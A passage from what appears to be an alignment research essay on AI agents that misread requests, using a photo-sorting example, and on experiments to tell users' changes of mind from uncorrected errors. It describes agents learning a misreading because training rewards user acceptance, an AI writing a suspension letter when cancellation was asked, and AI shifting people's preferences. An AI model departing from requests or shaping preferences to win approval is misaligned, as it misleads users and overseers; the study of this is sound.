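The law allows something similar. DeMott quotes a comment in the restatement that if a principal knew of an agent's similar past actions and acquiesced in them, this bears on how the agent may reasonably understand its instructions. If Ana knew about the albums by place and said nothing, a human assistant would be right to infer that she likes albums arranged that way. An agent with a memory may draw the same inference even if she didn't know about them. Herd raises the more general problem that when an AI works out how to interpret its goals and remembers its conclusions, it is in effect changing what it aims at.

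**An agent trained on acceptance can learn the misreading.** If a developer treats silence as approval, the 100 misreadings produce 70 signals that the agent was right and 30 that it was wrong. The agent can still learn the intended reading if it sometimes tries it. If principals accept the intended reading 95% of the time, training will favour it over the misreading, which they accept 70% of the time.

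Training an agent on acceptance can reinforce a misreading when the intended reading is harder to carry out. Sorting by person requires the agent to recognise faces, and Ana will see at once if her uncle is in her brother's album. Suppose people who want albums by person reject 35% of those albums because of wrong faces, but reject only 30% of albums sorted by place. Acceptance is then 65% for the intended reading and 70% for the misreading, so an agent trained on acceptance will learn to sort by place, which departs from the request every time.

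More training on the same signal won't fix this. The bound in *Low stakes alignment* allowed a loss of about 100 over 10,000 decisions and 1,000 over a million. Suppose that 2% of decisions contain a misreading that training scores as a success, and that each misreading adds 0.5 to the loss. The loss is 100 after 10,000 decisions, about equal to the bound. After a million it is 10,000, ten times the bound, because the training doesn't reduce the rate of these misreadings. Carroll and co-workers reach the related conclusion that methods which assume preferences are fixed may reward an AI for changing people's preferences in ways those people wouldn't want.

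How far this happens depends on what developers train on. Expert ratings, tests and direct questions to users can correct a training signal based on users' silence. An agent could also wait some weeks and then ask a small random sample of its users to compare the result with the alternative.

**Small errors in one direction add up across many users.** Suppose half a million travellers ask for "a good hotel near the station", and their agents take "good" to mean "with many reviews", which favours large chains. If this changes one booking in fifty, 10,000 bookings move to the chains. Each traveller gets an acceptable room and has little reason to complain. The effects on the hotel trade add up when most agents share one reading. If agents misread the word in many different ways, those effects would largely cancel out, although some travellers would still get rooms that weren't what they meant.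 A traveller can't see this pattern from a single booking, just as Fell's participants couldn't see that their agents all leaned the same way.

Christiano describes a more serious case, in which safeguards prevent any sudden large change but the situation deteriorates "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people can't understand. Anyone can understand a hotel booking, but because each person has little at stake, it is less likely that somebody will look at all the bookings together.

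### Which premises survive

The claim about a narrow target holds up best. An agent can follow a definite instruction from Ana without first making her preferences consistent, and misreading it is still an error even if she later changes her mind. The target is unclear only for details she left unsettled.

The claim that the stakes are bounded holds for single tasks that people can undo, such as sorting copies of photographs. It doesn't cover the total stakes when the same departure from a request recurs over years or across many users, and it is false for an email the agent has already sent.

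The claim that errors get caught isn't true in general, but agents can often correct a departure from the request when people notice it, still object to it and say so. That isn't enough to support the fourth premise, because complaints can improve a system only in the areas people complain about. The correctability argument is therefore strongest when the task is reversible, the principal had a definite wish and the agent states its interpretation before starting. When nobody checks the work closely, a low rate of complaints could mean that the agent gets most requests right or that it gets the same detail wrong every time.

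## How can a change of mind be told apart from a failure to correct?

If Ana keeps the albums by place, she may have changed her mind or she may not have corrected the agent. Her folder looks the same either way. Researchers could still estimate how often each happens by randomly giving many people different results and comparing what they keep.

### An experiment with random deliveries

Suppose several hundred people each record how they want an agent to organize a folder of family photographs, including whether to sort by person or by place, and then give it the folder. The researchers continue with those who want albums by person and exclude anyone with no preference, since the agent would have no preference to misread. The agent then delivers albums sorted by person to a random half and by place to the rest.

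Both sets of albums have to be equally well made. If the albums by person had wrong faces in them, people might keep the albums by place because they were more accurate, and people would seem more willing to accept a misreading than they are. The half who receive what they asked for show how often people request changes for reasons other than a misreading.

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a simple experiment of this kind. Students received either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar at random, and could swap by raising a card. About 90% kept what they had. If the two groups were the same size and ownership made no difference, about half would have kept their gift, whatever their tastes. For example, if 80% of students preferred mugs, 80% of mug owners and 20% of chocolate owners would keep their gift, which averages 50%. The same check works for albums. If 90% of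 people who receive albums by person keep them, and 70% of people who receive albums by place do, the average is 80% rather than 50%, which means many people are keeping whatever they received.

That average doesn't explain why they keep it. Further groups can help, as in this invented case, where everyone had asked for albums by person:

| Group | What people face | Share who end up with albums by place |
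|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delivery | Albums by place, which they can change by explaining what they meant and checking the new version | 70% |
| Free swap | The same albums, with a button that instantly replaces them with another finished arrangement | 45% |
| Blind choice | Both arrangements side by side, with neither in place and no hint of which one the agent would have delivered | 20% |

Of every 100 people who receive albums sorted by place in the ordinary way, 70 keep them. About 20 would have chosen them in a fair comparison, so they changed their minds on the merits. Only 45 would keep them if swapping took no effort, so another 25 (70 − 45) keep them because of the effort. The last 25 (45 − 20) would keep them even without that effort. Some of those favour whatever they already have, some have come to want the albums since receiving them, and some haven't noticed how the agent sorted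 them.

These are differences between groups, so nobody can tell from them which explanation applies to a particular person. Measuring them also requires a fairly large sample. With 100 people in each group, each 25-point difference would have a margin of error of about ±13 points.

### Separating the last 25 points

The researchers can find out how many people didn't notice the difference by asking them, but they should wait until the end, because asking earlier would alert people to it. They could ask how the agent sorted the pictures, then what the person had asked for, and only then whether the person had already noticed a difference. Some people will falsely claim that they had. The group with albums by person gives an idea of how often this happens, since the agent sorted their albums as they asked.

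Suppose 15 of the 45 people who keep the albums despite a free swap hadn't noticed the misreading. If their tastes match everyone else's, three of them (20%) would have chosen albums by place anyway, so not noticing accounts for about 12 of the 25 points. The other 13 points come from the albums already being in place and from adoption.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) uses a stricter test of whether people notice, called choice blindness. Its 50 participants compared pairs of written responses and gave reasons for their preferences. On some trials, the researchers presented the response a participant had rejected as the one they had chosen. A person who defends that response without objecting probably hasn't noticed the switch. The test is stricter than a closing question because it doesn't rely on people to remember what they noticed.

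A second judgement some weeks later helps explain the remaining 13 points. The researchers take a new batch of each person's photographs, arrange it both ways and repeat the blind choice. If only 20% of the people who received albums by place choose that arrangement, its earlier advantage came from the albums already being arranged that way and didn't carry over. If 33% choose it, they have probably adopted it.

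Even that wouldn't separate learning from drift, because people who have used only one arrangement know little about the other. The researchers could have everyone use both for a month, in random order, before making a final choice. If people learn what suits them, the order shouldn't affect that choice. If they drift towards what they were given first, those who started with albums by place should still choose that arrangement more often.

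### A letter of suspension

The closest experiment is in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), where an AI wrote a letter suspending something participants had asked to cancel. Of the 60 people in this condition, 45 sent the suspension letter, seven sent a letter that did cancel, and eight sent nothing. When the AI wrote the requested letter, 53 of 60 people sent it. A developer who counted only whether people sent a letter would have seen almost no difference between the two conditions (87% and 88%, respectively).

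When asked afterwards, 34 of the 45 people who had sent the suspension letter said they had intended suspension, and the other 11 still said cancellation. The 34 cases can't simply be called adoption because, as the researchers point out, answers given after sending the letter can't establish what anyone understood when they sent it. Some people may have preferred suspension once they saw it. Others may not have read the letter closely and then named what they had sent, or may have wanted their answer to match their action. A blind choice between the two letters would have shown how many people found suspension attractive on its merits.

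*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes closer to random delivery. People said whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI, then talked to a partner who did or didn't match that choice. The advantage of AI over human partners came mainly from people who had chosen an AI and received one. The AI offered about the same level of empathy whether or not people had chosen it. The researchers conclude that getting the partner they chose changed people's experience of the conversation more than the conversation itself. Similarly, people who asked for albums by person might enjoy albums by place less than people who asked for albums by place, even if the albums were identical. The paper also reports that AI support shifted preferences even when people hadn't chosen it, which is a reason to ask about preferences again later.

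### Turning the question round

An experiment measures groups, but Ana can apply the reversal test on her own. Bostrom and Ord devised it for debates about enhancing human abilities. When someone thinks that raising a quantity would make things worse, the test is to ask them whether lowering it would make things better. If they think lowering it would also make things worse, they are claiming that the present value is better than the values on either side of it. Few values can have that property, so they need to explain why the present one does. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias.

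Suppose an agent writes Ana a ten-page family history when she meant about twenty pages, and she says a longer one wouldn't be better. If she also says a shorter one wouldn't be better, the agent must have arrived at the best length despite misreading her request. That would be a coincidence unless she can point to a reason, such as having only ten pages' worth of letters and records.

Bostrom and Ord say that the test can also compare pairs of options and apply to personal decisions, so Ana could use it even though "by person" and "by place" aren't points on a scale. She could ask herself whether she would have had albums by person re-sorted by place. If she wouldn't change either set, she may be keeping whatever arrived. But the effort of re-sorting could also justify leaving either set alone. If that effort counted as 12, she would be right to do so as long as the two sets' values to her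 were less than 12 apart.

The double reversal test deals with such drawbacks. Bostrom and Ord imagine a poison in the water supply that will slightly lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent gene therapy that exactly offsets it. Most people would accept the therapy to keep intelligence where it is. Years later, the poison begins to disappear, so intelligence will rise. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent that. It is then hard to argue that the therapy would have been a bad idea without the poison, since the result is the same.

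The useful test is to make the alternative the default. Suppose Ana's photo program will re-sort everything by person unless she clicks "keep current albums". If she would click, she probably wants the albums sorted by place, but if she would let the change happen, she has been keeping them because switching took effort or because they were already there. Researchers could add this condition to the experiment as another group. If 70% keep the albums when that takes no action but only 25% click to save them, the outcome for many people depends on what happens when they do nothing.

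Bostrom and Ord also report a survey of Californian electricity customers that resembles a reversal test. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and both chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of the customers with more reliable service, 60.2% chose what they had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of the others, 58.3% chose what they had and 5.8% chose the more reliable group's service. The customers weren't randomly assigned to the groups, though, so some may already have had the service that suited their homes or businesses.

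The reversal test also can't show that a preference is a mistake. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for what exists and accept that mug owners may have grown fond of their mugs. If Ana has grown fond of her albums and would have grown equally fond of the other set, her preference depends on what the agent delivered, but keeping the albums may still be sensible.

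### Checking before the end

Agents can also make corrections more likely by asking people to check sooner. In the first of two studies in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), eight people each supervised AI agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game *Overcooked*. They checked every step of their first task but only the final result of the other four. Seven disliked checking only at the end. One complained that the results were "so far off from what I originally intended".

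Zhou and colleagues found that people usually went through four stages. They checked whether the final screen matched what they expected and, if it didn't, went through the agent's steps from the beginning to diagnose the problem. They then told the agent how to correct the first wrong step and waited while it redid the rest. People reached the diagnosis stage in 35 of the 40 trials and the correction stage in 33.

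That is evidence against the idea that people readily ratify whatever they get. But the researchers had asked participants to judge the results aloud, and many of the errors were blatant, such as hotel bookings for the wrong dates. People were less decisive about matters of taste. In two hotel trials, the cases most like Ana's, participants didn't identify an error, and the researchers found it hard to say what counted as one. For instance, they call it "not objectively wrong" for an agent to choose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport.

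Zhou and colleagues then built a model of when an agent should stop for a check. It minimizes the expected time needed to finish the task correctly. Suppose the person has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm(*j*) + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [diagnose(*i* + 1 to *m*) + correct(*m*) + redo(*m* to *j*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

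The person always spends time confirming. If there is no error, the time still needed is *V*(*j*), the expected time from step *j* onwards with the best choice of later checks. If there is an error, the sum covers each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* where the first error might be. The person inspects the steps up to *m* and explains the correction, the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*, and checking resumes from step *m* − 1. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no error is *p* to the power *j* − *i*. A program works backwards from the end of the task and picks the *j* with the smallest *T*(*i*, *j*) for each starting point *i*.

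Take an invented task with two steps. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step 5, explaining a correction 10, and redoing a step 60. These are the expected times, not counting the agent's first run:

| Chance that each step is right | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62.5 seconds | 68.5 seconds |
| 95% | 28.9 seconds | 22.4 seconds |

Checking halfway saves time with the less reliable agent because it avoids redoing a second step built on a mistake, but with the more reliable agent the extra check usually finds nothing. In the researchers' simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when reliability was 70% or lower, and a single check at the end when it was 99%.

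In a test of the model, 48 people supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image-editing and *Overcooked* tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task both with the model's checks and with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 people (81%) preferred them. People spent more time confirming but less time diagnosing, and the agent spent less time redoing work.

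The saving was about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, while late errors took 4.5% longer to deal with. A misread request usually affects the work from the start, so it should be among the errors where an early check helps most.

But the study measured time, and the model assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong and that a person who checks it will know which. The model leaves out tolerance, adoption and mistakes that people overlook even when asked to check. The chance that a step is right also has to account for the chance that the agent understood the request.

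### Showing what the agent could have done

A check helps less if people can't think of an alternative. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested a display for data analysis that shows alternatives after the agent has finished, so the agent doesn't have to interrupt people. Their 48 participants were familiar with statistics but weren't experts. Each considered two questions, one about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and one about fights between groups of capuchin monkeys. They saw a single analysis for one question and three or nine defensible analyses with different results for the other.

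The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result by dividing the change in a person's estimate by the distance between their first estimate and the result. On this measure, called weight of advice, someone who starts at 10, sees 20 and ends at 15 scores 0.5. Showing several analyses lowered the score by 0.28 on average, but it also added about 138 seconds of reviewing and made the task more demanding. Showing nine analyses instead of three made only small further differences.

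When the researchers asked what participants would try next, only six named a specific alternative, and ten said only that they would change the statistical model or the variables. People who see one finished result may therefore not realise what else they could have asked for. But the single result was always the lowest or highest available, so the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit for less extreme results. Participants also had no request of their own for the agent to misread.

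In *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026), 12 people said how they understood an ambiguous database question, then explored other readings before settling on one. Four said they hadn't noticed the ambiguity until they saw the other readings. Five found a version they considered more useful than the one they had first meant, even when their original was also available. These five choices are better evidence of a change of mind than keeping an existing result would be, because neither version was already in place and both were easy to choose. However, some of the changes only added something, such as a column of film titles, and the researchers had supplied the questions.

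An agent can also state its reading of the request beside each answer, as *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes, so that people can reject an answer to the wrong question. Human judges found that the stated reading matched the answer in over 90% of judgements, which is reliable enough to be useful. But the judges weren't principals deciding whether to correct an agent. Earlier studies of feedback, and of displays of requirements and assumptions, suggest that people still need to know what to look for.

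### Making a change reversible

Showing Ana an alternative won't help much if switching to it is difficult. In the invented experiment, 25 of the 70 people who kept albums by place would have changed them if switching took no effort. Real evidence is consistent with this, since people rejected fewer AI suggestions when they also had to enter the right figure.

An "undo" button doesn't guarantee that someone can switch back without losing anything. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions by whether a system can restore the earlier state exactly, make up for the change in another way, recover only with difficulty, or not recover at all. To guarantee a real restoration, a system needs the earlier state, permission to restore it, a tested recovery method, and protection for later work. The guarantee must also exclude effects outside the system's control. If Ana has spent a month adding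 captions to her albums, a one-click undo that deletes the captions would erase that work. No undo can take back an album that the agent has already posted to her grandmother.

*Can You Undo It?* tests software rather than people, so it doesn't show whether a reliable undo would lead people to make more corrections. The photography and co-writing experiments give reason to expect mixed effects, since an undo option may make people like a result less but also make them more willing to accept it.

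### What asking costs

Every check takes time, and people may start to approve without looking. Zhou and colleagues warn that overconfidence in an agent can lead people to check less or stop checking. They suggest that occasional checks would keep people involved as agents improve. But someone who approves everything an accurate agent proposes will nearly always be right, so experience won't correct the habit. Claude Code users rarely reject permission prompts, which fits this explanation, although most of the commands may have been fine. The checking study can't show whether approval becomes habitual, because its 48 participants had sessions of only about 15 minutes and nearly every trial contained an error.

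Approving a step without paying attention can be worse than not checking it at all. In the model, once a person confirms a step, the agent treats all earlier steps as correct and looks for errors only in later ones. If Ana approves "albums by place" without reading it, the agent will treat its misreading as her decision.

Asking early can also influence what people want. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that people may not know their preferences, or may change them when asked. Suppose Ana has no view on how to order the pictures within each album. The agent offers "by date" or "by location", and she picks "by date" for no particular reason. If she then behaves like the people in the noise experiments, she will treat that answer as a precedent and ask for the same order next time. The agent has avoided guessing, but its question may have created the preference it recorded.

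The options an agent offers matter too. In the study by Chan and colleagues, four people felt constrained by the readings they were offered, and one said they were "validating more, rather than being in control". Asking Ana to choose between albums by person and albums by place may keep her from thinking of one album for each decade. Agents that use examples and explanations to help people form preferences have the same problem, because they have to choose the examples.

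The experiment with random deliveries also has this problem, because it begins by asking people what they want. Writing down "by person" could strengthen a weak preference or help people notice when the albums don't match it, and either would make corrections look more common than they are in ordinary use. The researchers could measure this by questioning only a random half of the people beforehand, then comparing how many in each half keep albums by place. They would have to include people with no preference in both halves, since the researchers couldn't identify those people in the unquestioned half.
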